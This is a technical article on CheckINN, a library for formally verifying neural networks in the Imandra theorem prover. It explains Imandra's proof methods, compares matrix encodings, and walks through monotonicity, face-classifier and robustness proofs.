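# CheckINN: verifying neural networks inside the Imandra theorem prover

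## What CheckINN is and how Imandra proves things about programs

CheckINN is a software library for proving statements about neural networks. Its users write a network as an ordinary program in Imandra, a theorem prover whose logic is a pure subset of the programming language OCaml. A theorem prover is a program for stating theorems and building machine-checked proofs, partly by hand and partly automatically. "Pure" means that a function only computes a result and changes nothing outside itself, so the same code can run as a program and be the subject of a proof. A proof covers every input to which the theorem applies, whereas testing can usually try only a small fraction of them.

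Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues (2022) presented the library in *CheckINN* at PPDP 2022, a symposium on declarative programming in Tbilisi. A shorter companion paper, *Neural Networks in Imandra* (Desmartin, Passmore and Komendantskaya, 2022), compares several ways of storing a network's weights and their effects on the proofs. Remi Desmartin had already formalised networks in Imandra for his master's thesis at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where he graduated in 2021, according to his Edinburgh Robotics profile, *Remi Desmartin*. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Matthew Daggitt worked at the same university. Grant Passmore came from Imandra Inc., which built the prover for checking financial systems. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) lists Goldman Sachs among Imandra's users.

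Many tools for verifying neural networks existed in 2022, but each could verify only a narrow range of properties. Desmartin and colleagues cite three earlier attempts in languages with strong proof facilities. A library in Coq, a long-established theorem prover, proved general facts about very small networks that model biological neurons. MLCert, also in Coq, imported networks from Python and proved bounds on how well they generalise from training data to new data. It did not prove robustness, the property that a small change to an input leaves the answer the same or nearly the same. A formalisation in F*, a language whose types can carry logical conditions, proved only robustness; Komendantskaya was one of its authors. Dedicated solvers, programs built only to decide questions about trained networks, handled much larger networks than any theorem prover did, but they could not do induction,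 so they could not prove statements about networks of every size.

CheckINN uses Imandra because its authors think real verification projects need one language that offers readable, executable code, automation for routine proofs, a search for counterexamples, and a way for people to step in when the automation stalls. Building on these features, CheckINN lets users choose the kind of property to prove, the network architecture, the matrix representation, and whether to use real numbers or integers. Its authors knew of no earlier prover that offered all four choices.

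### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, built as a chain of layers. Each layer computes

L(x) = a(x · w + b)

where x is the layer's input, w a matrix of weights and b a list of biases. The dot stands for the product of x with each row of w: multiply the entries pairwise and add up. The activation function a then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. A network with l layers is the composition F(x) = L_l(… L_2(L_1(x)) …). Training sets the weights and biases, and verification of the kind CheckINN does begins once training is over.

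The activation function in most of this work is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = 2·h2 − h1

In the notation of the layer formula, the first layer has the weight rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and the second has one row, (−1, 2), and no activation function. All biases are 0. For the input (0, 1), h1 and h2 both equal 1, so y = −1 + 2 = 1. For (1, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so y = −3.

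### Structural and reachability properties

A reachability property states that if the input to one trained network meets a given condition, the output meets another. An example for the small network is "if x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, then y is at most 1". Robustness has this form, with "the input lies close to this image" as the input condition, and so do the safety requirements in the field's best-known benchmark.

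A structural property is a statement about every network that has a certain feature, whatever its size. CheckINN's first example is monotonicity, which says that in any fully connected network whose weights and biases are all positive, raising positive inputs never lowers an output. ("Fully connected" means that every number in a layer's input feeds into every number in its output.) The small network has two negative weights, so the theorem does not apply to it, and raising x1 from 0 to 1 lowered y from 1 to −3. Structural properties take no extra effort for a large network, but the example suggests why they are hard to use. Somebody has to find a feature that real trained networks have and that implies something worth knowing, which Desmartin and colleagues admit is by no means easy.

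Dedicated solvers check reachability properties by searching for an input that breaks the property. Solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou write the network and the property as linear constraints, except that each ReLU may need a split into two cases: its input is at least 0 and passes through unchanged, or its input is negative and the output is 0. Within each combination of cases, all the constraints are linear, so standard methods can decide whether a solution exists. If no combination has a solution, the property holds.

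A person can check by hand that the small network never outputs y greater than 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The quantity 2·x1 + x2 is never negative in that range, so the first ReLU needs no case split. If x2 ≥ x1, the network reduces to y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 1. If x2 < x1, it reduces to y = −(2·x1 + x2), which is at most 0. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and much of the design of these solvers is aimed at avoiding most of them. Such a solver cannot start on a structural property, because the property specifies neither the weights nor the number of ReLUs.

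### Code that is also logic

In Imandra the small network is a few lines of code, and so is the property:

```
let relu x = if x >. 0. then x else 0.

let net x1 x2 =
  let h1 = relu (2. *. x1 +. x2) in
  let h2 = relu (x2 -. x1) in
  2. *. h2 -. h1

verify (fun x1 x2 ->
  0. <=. x1 && x1 <=. 1. && 0. <=. x2 && x2 <=. 1.
  ==> net x1 x2 <=. 1.)
```

The dots mark operations on real numbers. Typing `net 0. 1.` runs the network and returns 1. The user asks Imandra for a proof with the last command. Passmore and colleagues explain that a theorem in Imandra is a function that returns true or false, and proving it means showing that it returns true for every possible argument. Nothing has to be translated into a separate specification language, so no mistakes can arise in translation.

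Imandra computes with exact numbers, while networks in Python normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded. Desmartin and colleagues acknowledge that moving from one number system to another can invalidate a proof, and they leave the problem open.

Imandra accepts a recursive function, one that calls itself, only after proving that it terminates on every input. Imandra's manual page *Proving Program Termination* gives the reason. If Imandra accepted the definition f x = f x + 1, which never returns a value, subtracting f x from both sides would give 0 = 1, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. To prove termination, Imandra needs a measure, a quantity that gets strictly smaller with each recursive call and cannot shrink forever. It often finds one automatically. Imandra accepts a function that adds up the numbers from x down to 0 if the function stops at x ≤ 0, but rejects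 it if it stops only at x = 0, because a negative x would count down forever.

The small network contains no recursion, so it needs no termination proof. A function that runs a network of any length does need one, because it applies the first layer and then calls itself on the list of remaining layers. The list gets shorter with each call, so the function terminates. Imandra later reuses this proof to choose the form of an induction. Because each call removes the first layer, Imandra proves a statement for an empty list of layers, then proves it for a longer list on the assumption that it holds for the list without its first layer.

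### The waterfall

The waterfall is Imandra's automatic proof routine, which a user calls by writing `[@@auto]` after a theorem. Robert Boyer and J Moore devised the original in the 1970s, and Imandra's developers adapted it to a language with types and with functions that take other functions as arguments. Imandra's *Waterfall* describes the stages. A goal starts at the first stage, and whenever a stage changes it, the resulting goals go back into a pool and start again from the first stage.

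1. Simplification expands definitions, applies lemmas that the user has already proved, calls decision procedures for arithmetic and data types, and splits the goal into cases. Most goals that the waterfall settles, it settles here.
2. An unrolling check looks briefly for a counterexample, and occasionally finds a proof.
3. Destructor elimination changes how the goal refers to data. If it mentions the head and the tail of a list x, Imandra names them a and b and writes the list as a::b, a form that suits induction better.
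4. Fertilisation takes an equation among the assumptions, substitutes one side for the other in the conclusion, and discards the equation. Its main purpose is to make the goal as simple as possible before induction. When an induction is already under way, Imandra prefers a restricted version, designed to make use of the induction's assumption.
5. Generalisation replaces a repeated expression with a fresh variable. A more general statement can be easier to prove by induction, but it can also be false, so Imandra first tries to refute it by unrolling.
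6. Induction splits what is left into a base case and a step, and sends both back to the top.

In a short example from the manual's *Attributes*, Imandra proves that joining two lists gives a list whose length is the sum of their lengths. Simplification makes no progress at first because the lists have no known length. Imandra finds three possible inductions, merges them into two, rejects one as flawed, and inducts on the first list. Simplification then proves both cases, and the whole search takes about a twentieth of a second.

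Imandra seldom proves harder theorems on the first attempt. When a goal passes every stage unchanged, Imandra stops and prints the points where it got stuck, with suggestions for lemmas. The user proves a lemma, installs it as a rule for the simplifier, and tries again. The developers consider a good set of such rules perhaps the most powerful control a user has, and in practice the human work goes into building that set.

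### Unrolling, blast and runnable counterexamples

Plain `verify`, as in the code above, uses unrolling rather than induction. Unrolling expands recursive definitions step by step up to a limit. In the algorithm Passmore and colleagues give, Imandra negates the goal and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints has a solution. At first, Imandra leaves every recursive call unexpanded and excludes any solution that depends on the body of the called function. If the solver still finds a solution, it is a true counterexample. Otherwise, the solver identifies which unexpanded calls prevented a solution, and Imandra replaces one of them with the function's body and repeats the search. If the solver finds no solution and none of the unexpanded calls is the reason, no counterexample exists at any depth, and the goal is a theorem.

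What unrolling can prove or refute depends on the recursion in the goal. According to Imandra's *Unrolling*, the method always reaches a verdict, in principle, on goals with only non-recursive functions, data types and linear arithmetic. The small network falls in that class, so unrolling is enough to prove y ≤ 1 on the unit square. For a wider class of recursive functions, unrolling will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but it may never prove a true statement. The manual gives the example of a function that counts down from x to 0 and then returns 1. With the default limit of 100 steps, Imandra proves that the result is 1 for all x below 99. It gives up on the same claim for all x below 100, although that is also true, and the manual recommends induction instead.

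The third tool, Blast, runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and turns the goal into a Boolean satisfiability problem, a question about variables that can only be true or false. It is meant for hard combinatorial problems over bounded whole numbers, and in 2022 it could not handle real numbers. To use it, Desmartin and colleagues had to work with quantised networks, whose weights have been converted to integers. The small network already has integer weights. If each of its inputs must be 0 or 1, there are only four possible input combinations, with outputs 0, 1, −2 and −3. A proof that y ≤ 1 for those four combinations would not cover inputs such as x1 = 0.3.

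When a goal is false, Imandra returns the counterexample as a value in the language. If the property above had claimed y ≤ 0, the prover would have returned numbers for x1 and x2, perhaps 0 and 1, stored under names that the user can pass to `net` to see the violation. Passmore and colleagues almost always start with unrolling for this reason, since first versions of models and theorems tend to contain mistakes, and seeing them takes less effort than failing to prove something untrue. The company has since moved to a successor, ImandraX, which keeps this approach. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which any goal can go both to a bounded search and to a full inductive proof, with counterexamples that users can still run.

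Proving a structural property for networks of every size requires induction, which the waterfall provides. Unrolling is enough when the user only needs a theorem about lists of one fixed length, because all the recursion can then be expanded. Blast seems suited to reachability properties, which need arithmetic more than induction. It settled robustness questions for a small image classifier but did not finish on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. For those networks, CheckINN used the waterfall's simplifier instead, which worked on part of the benchmark only after the networks were pruned and the matrices were stored differently.

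## Three ways to represent a weight matrix, and what each does to the proofs

In the code for the small network, each weight is part of a hand-written formula. Desmartin and colleagues start with a similar program, which identifies three kinds of iris from four measurements. They soon drop this approach because writing layers with hundreds of weights by hand is infeasible and invites mistakes. A general library has to store each layer's weights as a matrix, and CheckINN implements three ways to do this: lists of lists, functions from positions to values, and records. None of these was new. The F* formalisation stored matrices as lists, the Coq library for biological neurons used records for single neurons, and James Wood had compared lists with functions in the language Agda, though not for neural networks. CheckINN's contribution was to find out how the choice affects automatic proof.

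In all three encodings, the biases form the first column of the weight matrix, and each layer puts a 1 in front of its input, so a single dot product per row applies both the weights and the bias. The first layer of the small network has the rows (0, 2, 1) and (0, −1, 1), and the input (x1, x2) becomes (1, x1, x2). The second row gives 0·1 + (−1)·x1 + 1·x2 = x2 − x1, as before.

### Lists of lists

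As a list of rows, the matrix is one line:

```
let w1 = [[0; 2; 1]; [0; -1; 1]]
```

A list in OCaml is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list. To look up a position, a function drops the first element and calls itself on the rest until the count reaches 0. To read the entry in row 1, column 2 (counting both from 0), Imandra has to expand two calls to get to the row and three more to get to the number. Each call tests whether the list is empty and whether the count is 0. One layer in the aircraft networks has 50 rows of 51 numbers, so reading its last entry takes 101 calls. The dot product takes fewer calls per entry because it moves along two lists in step instead of starting again from the front, but it still needs a recursive call for every entry.

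Lists can also have the wrong length. In F*, a type can state the dimensions of a matrix, so a program that multiplies mismatched matrices fails to compile. Imandra's types cannot express this, and CheckINN checks dimensions while the program runs. Its matrix operations return a value of a result type, which is either `Ok` with an answer or `Error` with a message. The operator `>>=` chains the layers:

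```
let net x = layer1 x >>= layer2
```

If `layer1` returns `Ok`, the operator passes the answer to `layer2`; if it returns `Error`, the operator skips `layer2` and passes the error on. For example, if a user gives the small network three inputs instead of two, the first layer has to match four numbers against rows of three, and the network outputs an error message. This error handling clutters the code and adds checks that the prover has to work through along with the arithmetic. Even comparisons need special versions, because `<=` applies to numbers and not to results that may be errors.

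### Convolutional layers and imported networks

CheckINN builds its image networks on lists too. A fully connected layer takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional layer does, by sliding a small matrix called a filter across the image and measuring how well each patch matches it. For an image J and a filter K with k rows and k columns, the result is a matrix M, called a feature map, with the entries

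M[i, n] = Σₛ Σₚ K[s, p] · J[i+s, n+p]

where s and p run from 0 to k − 1. An image with h rows and w columns gives a feature map with h − k + 1 rows and w − k + 1 columns. Here a filter for a falling diagonal meets an image of one:

```
J = 1 0 0      K = 1 0      M = 2 0
    0 1 0          0 1          0 2
    0 0 1
```

Desmartin and colleagues compute the double sum as the dot product of the filter with a block of the image. One function cuts out a block, takes the dot product, and calls itself on the block one column to the left. It starts at the right-hand edge so that the column number falls with each call, which lets Imandra prove that the function terminates. An outer loop repeats this for each row. A filter taller or wider than the image produces an error, and for colour images the filter needs as many channels as the image.

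Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each block of values with its maximum or average. Their code closely follows that of the convolutional layer, with a maximum or an average in place of the dot product. In the example, pooling M with a 2-by-2 block and taking the maximum leaves the single number 2. A flattening layer then turns the remaining matrices into one vector for the fully connected layers at the end. Users can chain any number of these layers in any order, as long as each layer's output has the dimensions the next one needs.

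CheckINN includes a Python script that reads a network saved from Keras, a Python library for training networks, and writes an Imandra module with the weights of each layer. The user applies a general layer function to each layer's weights to get a function from inputs to outputs, then joins the layers with `>>=`. CheckINN infers the input size from the weights, so the user doesn't have to declare it. Desmartin and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of convolutional networks in an interactive theorem prover.

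### Functions from positions to values

A matrix can also be a function that takes a query and returns a number. The query is a request for the number of rows, the number of columns, or the value at some position:

```
type query = Rows | Cols | Value of int * int

let w1 = function
  | Rows -> 2
  | Cols -> 3
  | Value (0, 1) -> 2
  | Value (0, 2) -> 1
  | Value (1, 1) -> -1
  | Value (1, 2) -> 1
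  | _ -> 0
```

To read row 1, column 2, Imandra replaces `w1 (Value (1, 2))` with the result on the matching line, without recursion, however large the matrix is. For the aircraft networks, a script puts the weights in a map, which is a table of keys and values with a default, and the function looks up positions there. Imandra has a decision procedure for such tables. Imandra does not allow functions inside data structures, so a record cannot hold the two dimensions separately alongside a function for the entries.

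The last line of the code returns 0 for the two biases and for every position outside the matrix. This suits pruned networks, since a removed weight needs no entry. It also makes the result type unnecessary, because a lookup always returns a number. But mistakes in the dimensions can now go unnoticed. If an input is too short, the missing numbers count as 0, whereas the list version would have reported an error.

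In the function encoding, many matrix operations become short formulas. The transpose of a matrix m, for example, returns `m (Value (j, i))` for the query `Value (i, j)`, and matrix addition adds the values at the same position. With lists, both operations have to take the matrices apart and build a new one recursively. The function encoding still needs recursion for the dot product, which adds up a whole row of products. CheckINN does this with a fold, a recursive function that visits the entries one after another and accumulates a result. That fold is the only recursion left in the matrix code that the aircraft proofs use.

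### ReLU rules and shared expressions

Quick access to the weights does not help with the case splits that ReLU causes. Its definition contains an `if`, and whenever the simplifier expands it without knowing the sign of the input, the goal splits in two. Desmartin and colleagues therefore first have Imandra prove two small lemmas:

- if x ≥ 0, then relu x = x
- if x ≤ 0, then relu x = 0

CheckINN installs both lemmas as forward-chaining rules. Imandra's documentation defines such a rule as a theorem with trigger terms, which together must contain all the theorem's free variables. The trigger here is `relu x`. When the goal contains an expression of this form and the condition of one of the lemmas holds, Imandra adds that lemma's equation to the facts available for the proof. CheckINN also disables the definition of `relu` so that the simplifier cannot turn it back into an `if`.

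On the small network with inputs between 0 and 1, the rules lead to the same cases as the proof by hand. The first lemma resolves the first ReLU because its input cannot be negative. Neither lemma applies to the second ReLU until the proof splits on the sign of its input, so `relu (x2 - x1)` stays in the goal as a single expression until then. The rules cannot remove that split, but they avoid splits that the rest of the goal makes unnecessary.

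The simplifier also avoids repeated work by storing a goal as a graph in which a repeated expression appears only once, and by caching results it has already computed. Imandra's *Simplification* shows the effect on the textbook definition of the Fibonacci numbers, where each call makes two more. Ordinary evaluation of `fib 200` would take about 10⁴² calls, but the simplifier expands the definition 201 times and returns the answer in 0.04 seconds.

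Writing out a fully connected network produces much the same repetition. With 50 numbers per layer and no pruning, the formula for one number in the first layer would appear 50 times in the second layer and 2,500 times in the third, but Imandra stores it once. Imandra also leaves the folds that define the dot products unexpanded until its heuristics suggest that the proof needs them. Desmartin and colleagues contrast this with Reluplex, which starts with all the linear algebra written out and then works to recover the laziness and sharing.

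Imandra's standard automation settled properties of some of the pruned aircraft networks when matrices were represented as functions and the two ReLU rules were used. It had settled none when matrices were lists, even after pruning. Desmartin and colleagues say that the improvement came "for free" with the change of representation. But that change may not explain all of the improvement, since the successful proofs also used the ReLU rules, and they report no runs that combine those rules with lists.

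### Real-valued weights

The function `w1` above returns a whole number for every query. But most trained networks have weights such as 0.05374, and a function in Imandra has one result type, so if the entries are real numbers, the numbers of rows and columns must be real too. Lists do not have this problem, and inductive proofs over them work for both real and integer weights. Desmartin and colleagues tried three remedies for the function encoding.

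One option was to tag each result, for example `Int 3` for a dimension or `Val 0.05374` for a weight. Code that reads the matrix must then check the tag before using the number, which brings back the pattern matching that the function encoding had avoided. Performance dropped in a few trial runs on the aircraft networks.

Another was to accept real-valued dimensions, so that the small matrix has 2.0 rows and 3.0 columns and its positions are pairs of real numbers. Running the code is no harder than before, but Imandra no longer accepts the fold, because it cannot prove by itself that the fold terminates. The fold starts in the last row and column and works backwards. On the small matrix it visits

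(1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0)

and stops. The column number jumps from 0 back up to 2 when the row changes, so it cannot serve as the measure on its own. The pair can, if rows count first: at each step either the row number falls, or it stays the same and the column number falls. For non-negative whole numbers, such a sequence must end. For real numbers it need not, since 1, ½, ¼ and so on keeps falling forever without going below 0. The fold always subtracts exactly 1, so it does in fact stop, but "smaller" among real numbers is not enough to prove that.

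Desmartin and colleagues fixed this by converting the real numbers to whole numbers inside the measure. They defined a floor function, which rounds a non-negative real number down by counting up from below, and had Imandra prove some lemmas about it. These include that a larger number never has a smaller floor, and that adding 1 to a number always raises its floor, so subtracting 1 lowers it as long as the result is not negative. The measure is then a pair of whole numbers, and Imandra accepts the fold. Nobody has to repeat this work for a new network. They then verified real-valued versions of the pruned aircraft networks with the same automatic tactic as before, and the change to real numbers did not make the proofs much slower. They concede that it is inelegant to store a matrix's number of columns as a real number, such as 3.0.

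The last remedy was the record, which has named fields that can have different types:

```
let w1 = {
  rows = 2;
  cols = 3;
  vals = Map.add (0, 1) 2. @@ Map.add (0, 2) 1. @@
         Map.add (1, 1) (-1.) @@ Map.add (1, 2) 1. @@
         Map.const 0.
}
```

`Map.const 0.` is a table with 0 everywhere, and each `Map.add` sets one entry. The dimensions are whole numbers and the weights are real numbers, with no tags or floor function. The entries have to be in a map because Imandra must be able to test whether two records are equal, and no program can decide in general whether two functions are equal.

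Reading an entry is still direct, since Imandra takes the field `vals` and looks up (1, 2). Operations that produce a new matrix are harder. In the function encoding, the sum of two matrices is a formula that Imandra evaluates only at the positions a proof needs. A record needs a finished table, so the code has to go through every position and insert the results one by one. For two matrices of 50 rows and 51 columns, that takes more than 2,500 recursive calls, each of which checks whether to stop. These checks multiply the case splits. On the pruned aircraft networks, none of the tests that had finished with functions finished with records.

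### Matching the encoding to the proof

Lists suit proofs of structural properties because they are recursive, though the same recursion slows down proofs about one trained network. An induction can remove rows from a matrix stored as a list, just as it removes layers from a network. A matrix stored as a function contains no smaller matrix, so an induction would have to run over its dimensions instead. Reachability proofs need little induction, and storing matrices as functions removes most of the recursion that would otherwise get in the way of the arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues ran their experiments only in Imandra, but they expect the same trade-off in other theorem provers, including Coq, Isabelle/HOL, PVS and ACL2, because functional programs have a similar form in those systems.

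CheckINN's three encodings are separate pieces of code with no theorem connecting them, so a user who wants both kinds of proof about one network cannot assume that a fact proved about networks made of lists also holds for a network stored as a function. The monotonicity theorem does not automatically cover even the library's general list layers, because Desmartin and colleagues proved it for simpler definitions that keep weights and biases separate and do not track errors. They used these definitions because induction works better on them. To apply a theorem to another version of a network, someone would have to prove that the two versions give the same output for every input. That proof would have to assume that all the dimensions match, because when they don't, the list version returns an error and the function version returns a number.

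## The properties proved: monotonicity, image features and robustness

### Monotonicity

The monotonicity theorem states that if all the weights and biases of a fully connected network are positive, raising positive inputs never lowers an output. With negative weights, an output can fall, as it does in the small network. When x1 rises from 0 to 1 with x2 fixed at 1, y falls from 1 to −3, and the two weights of −1 each cause half of the fall. The −1 in the first layer lowers the second ReLU's output from 1 to 0, and the second layer multiplies that output by 2, so y falls by 2. The first ReLU's output rises from 1 to 3, but the second layer multiplies it by −1, so y falls by another 2. If both of these weights were 1 instead, y would rise from 3 to 7.

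Imandra's waterfall did not prove the theorem at the first attempt. It found six possible inductions, merged them into two, and chose the one that removes the first layer at each step. The inputs to the shorter network are then the first layer's outputs for the original and the raised input, so Imandra can use the induction's assumption only if those outputs meet the theorem's own conditions. To establish that they do, Desmartin and colleagues supplied two lemmas:

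- If a layer's weights, biases and input are all positive, so is its output.
- Under the same conditions, raising the input to a single layer never lowers its output.

The waterfall proved both lemmas automatically, then used them as rewrite rules to prove the theorem. The log of the finished proof also contains two forward-chaining rules, and Desmartin and colleagues mention "a handful" of auxiliary lemmas in the companion paper, so the human help went slightly beyond the two lemmas. They found that similar proofs in the Coq library for biological neurons needed more guidance.

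The theorem is narrower than it looks, because when the weights, biases and inputs are all positive, no ReLU receives a negative number. Every ReLU then passes its input through unchanged, so the whole network computes a single linear function. For example, the altered small network computes y = 4·x1 + 3·x2 for all positive inputs, which doesn't require a hidden layer.

Mathematically, the condition on the weights is enough by itself to prove monotonicity, because multiplying by positive weights, adding the same bias and applying ReLU all preserve the order of two inputs. A theorem with only that condition would also cover networks whose ReLUs switch on and off, and its proof would not need the first lemma. But ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so with or without the extra condition, the theorem would mostly apply to networks deliberately built to be monotone.

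### Happy and sad faces

Desmartin and colleagues concede that monotonicity may not seem very useful in practice. They designed a second example to explore how structural reasoning could help verify an image classifier. They trained a small convolutional network on a toy data set of 144 different images of happy and sad faces, each 9 by 9 pixels, and it classified all of them correctly. They aimed to prove that the network classifies as happy every face that meets a human definition of "happy". By that definition, a happy face has a smile, made up of a left and a right diagonal on either side of the mouth, joined by a horizontal line.

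The plan follows the image through the network, starting with the filters, which have to respond to a smile. A person would probably choose filters that look like small diagonals, but the trained 2-by-2 filters looked different and had no clear interpretation. Both kinds still produced a well-defined pattern in the pooling layer, with two small diagonals in the bottom corners. Desmartin and colleagues therefore call a filter adequate if a smiling face produces this pattern, whatever the filter looks like.

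The final layer then has to turn the pattern into the right answer. It has two outputs, a score for "happy" and a score for "sad". Let a be the pooling layer's output, flattened into a list of n numbers, and let wx and wy be the weights for the happy and the sad score. Leaving the activation function aside, the network answers "happy" if

a · wx > a · wy

This would be easy to prove if every weight in wx were larger than its counterpart in wy and the numbers in a were positive. But in trained networks, the happy weights tend to be larger where a smile produces high values and smaller elsewhere, so the lemma that Desmartin and colleagues propose compares the weights only at the positions with high values.

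Write a* for the mean of the numbers in a, and a_max for the largest. A value aᵢ is extreme if

aᵢ > a* + (a_max − a*)/2

which means that it lies more than halfway from the mean to the maximum. The list a has a distinct pattern if each of its values is either extreme or below the mean. The Extreme Values Lemma then states that if a has a distinct pattern, and wx is larger than wy at every extreme position, then a · wx > a · wy.

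Without further restrictions the lemma is false. Take

a = (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)
wx = (1, 0, 0, 0)
wy = (0.9, 5, 5, 5)

The mean of a is 0.325, so a value must exceed 0.6625 to be extreme. Only the first value does, and the others are below the mean, so a has a distinct pattern. At the first position, wx is larger, 1 against 0.9. But the happy score is 1 and the sad score is 0.9 + 3 · 0.5 = 2.4, because large weights at the other positions outweigh the small advantage at the first.

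Desmartin and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma needs restrictions. They treat each workable set of restrictions as a possible definition of a "well-tuned" final layer, and they give two such sets, R1 and R2.

R1 requires every value in a to be 0 or 1, with at least one of each, so the extreme values are exactly the 1s. Positions with a 0 contribute nothing to either score, so each score is the sum of its weights at the extreme positions, where wx is always larger. If the 0.1s in the example become 0s, the weights of 5 no longer contribute and the happy score is higher, at 1 to 0.9.

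For the machine proof, Desmartin and colleagues stored a, wx and wy as one list of triples, each labelled "extreme" or "normal". An extreme triple must have aᵢ = 1 and the larger weight in wx, a normal triple must have aᵢ = 0, and the list must contain at least one extreme triple. This form suits induction, and the waterfall proved the lemma for lists of any length without help. It automatically added a second induction inside the first. This was needed because, when the first triple is extreme, the rest of the list may contain no other extreme triple, and then the assumption about the shorter list does not apply. The statement that Imandra proved contains neither the mean nor the maximum, so the link between the labels and the definition of an extreme value rests on the short argument by hand.

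R2 allows any positive values in a, but every weight must be 0 or 1, and enough of the values must be extreme. If m of the n values are extreme, the condition is

m ≥ n / (1.5 + a_max/(2a*))

The reason is a worst-case count. At an extreme position wx is larger than wy, so the weights there must be 1 and 0. The happy score is therefore at least the sum of the m extreme values, each of which exceeds (a* + a_max)/2. The sad score is highest when wy has a 1 at all the other positions, and even then it is at most the sum of n − m values below a*. The happy score is bound to win if

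m · (a* + a_max)/2 ≥ (n − m) · a*

and this rearranges to the condition above. The condition excludes, for instance, a list with one 1 and nine values of 0.3, for which the sad score could reach 2.7 against a happy score of 1.

That argument works for any length, but Imandra could not complete the general proof automatically. This time Desmartin and colleagues had to define the mean, the maximum and the number of extreme values as recursive functions, and proving all the necessary facts about them would have been laborious. They used unrolling on lists of fixed length. Imandra proved the lemma for lists of length 8, the longest it could handle within 300 seconds. This problem has 24 variables, and the proof covers all their values that satisfy R2. Before the proof succeeded, unrolling also produced counterexamples that led them to strengthen some of the conditions.

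Eight numbers may be too few even for the toy network. A 2-by-2 filter turns a 9-by-9 image into an 8-by-8 feature map, and pooling that map in 2-by-2 blocks would leave 16 numbers.

Desmartin and colleagues sketched the full classification theorem but did not prove it for their trained network. Meeting R1 would require the network to round its pooling values to 0 or 1, and meeting R2 would require training that produces weights of 0 and 1 in the final layer. The proof would also have to show that every face meeting the definition produces the pattern in the pooling layer. They call the rest of the proof trivial once R1 or R2 holds, but it depends on the particular filters, and they had only observed how the network behaved with the trained ones. A finished theorem would also have covered only clear cases. They point out that the reason for using a neural network is to handle distorted or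 badly angled pictures, for which a fixed definition of a smile fails.

### Four definitions of robustness

Robustness properties deal with altered images directly, though only with small alterations. They concern an original image x̂ and all the images x within a distance ε of it, which together form a ball around x̂. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, distinguished four definitions that different training methods imply, and CheckINN includes all four. For a network f and every x in the ball, they require the following:

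- Classification robustness: the correct class has the highest score in f(x).
- Standard robustness: the distance between f(x) and f(x̂) is at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the distance between f(x) and f(x̂) is at most L times the distance between x and x̂.
- Approximate classification robustness: the score of the correct class is at least η.

Classification robustness is the simplest form of robustness, and Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* works through it in detail. (Vehicle is a language for stating properties of neural networks.) But it can give odd results on ambiguous images. Casadio and colleagues imagine a handwritten digit to which a network gives a 51% probability of being a 7. If a slight change to the image lowers this to 49%, the answer may flip to 9, which violates classification robustness although the network's output has barely changed. If the change raises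 it to 91%, the answer stays the same and the jump violates only standard robustness, so neither property implies the other.

Lipschitz robustness is stronger than standard robustness. Every image in the ball is within ε of the original, so the Lipschitz property with constant L implies the standard one with δ = ε·L. The converse is false because, for an image extremely close to the original, the Lipschitz property allows almost no change in the output, while the standard property still allows a change of δ.

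The approximate version is designed for training. Picking the highest score is not differentiable, so gradient-based training cannot use it, but it can push a single score above a threshold. Casadio and colleagues call this version "strong" and show that it implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is more than 0.5, because no other class can then have a higher score.

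### The robustness results

Desmartin and colleagues tested all four properties on one happy and one sad face, using blast on a quantised version of a convolutional network stored as lists. They set ε = 1, δ = 1, L = 2 and η = 1.

| Property | Happy face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | refuted, 96 s | refuted, 89 s |
| Standard robustness | proved, 107 s | proved, 108 s |
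| Lipschitz robustness | proved, 111 s | proved, 117 s |
| Approximate classification robustness | refuted, 90 s | proved, 89 s |

Blast proved or refuted the property in all eight cases with no lemmas from the user, and each property took one line of code to check. If converting the weights to integers had made the network misclassify the original face, that face would itself be a counterexample to classification robustness, so a refutation does not necessarily show that a small change to the image caused the misclassification.

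The sad face satisfies the approximate property but not classification robustness, which that property is supposed to approximate. This is possible because a quantised network's scores are whole numbers that need not add up to 1. For some image in the ball, the sad score is at least 1, as η requires, but the happy score is as high or higher.

How much the proofs establish depends on which images the ball contains. Desmartin and colleagues mention the option of restricting inputs to 9-by-9 matrices of 0s and 1s to reduce the search. In their printed definition of standard robustness, distance is the number of entries that differ. If the tests used both settings, a radius of 1 means changing at most one pixel, so the ball contains the original image and 81 variants. Running the network on those 82 images would prove or disprove all four properties almost instantly, without a theorem prover.

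The task would be much larger with other settings. If a pixel could have any whole-number value, changing one pixel would give unlimited variants, so testing could not cover them all. If distance meant the largest change to any single pixel, as in the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, a radius of 1 would include all 2⁸¹ possible black-and-white images.

The two Lipschitz proofs add nothing to the standard robustness proofs if both kinds used the same distances. Blast handles only integers, so the pixels are whole numbers, and two different images are at least 1 apart by any of the usual measures. The Lipschitz property with L = 2 therefore allows the output to change by at least 2 whenever the image changes. Standard robustness with δ = 1 already limits that change to 1, so it implies the Lipschitz property.

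If the distance between outputs also counts changed entries, the Lipschitz property holds for any network, because there are only two scores and the property always allows two to change. Standard robustness would still rule out networks in which changing one pixel alters both scores. But it too would hold for any network if the output were just the chosen class, as in one example in the appendix by Desmartin and colleagues, because a single number cannot differ in more than one entry.

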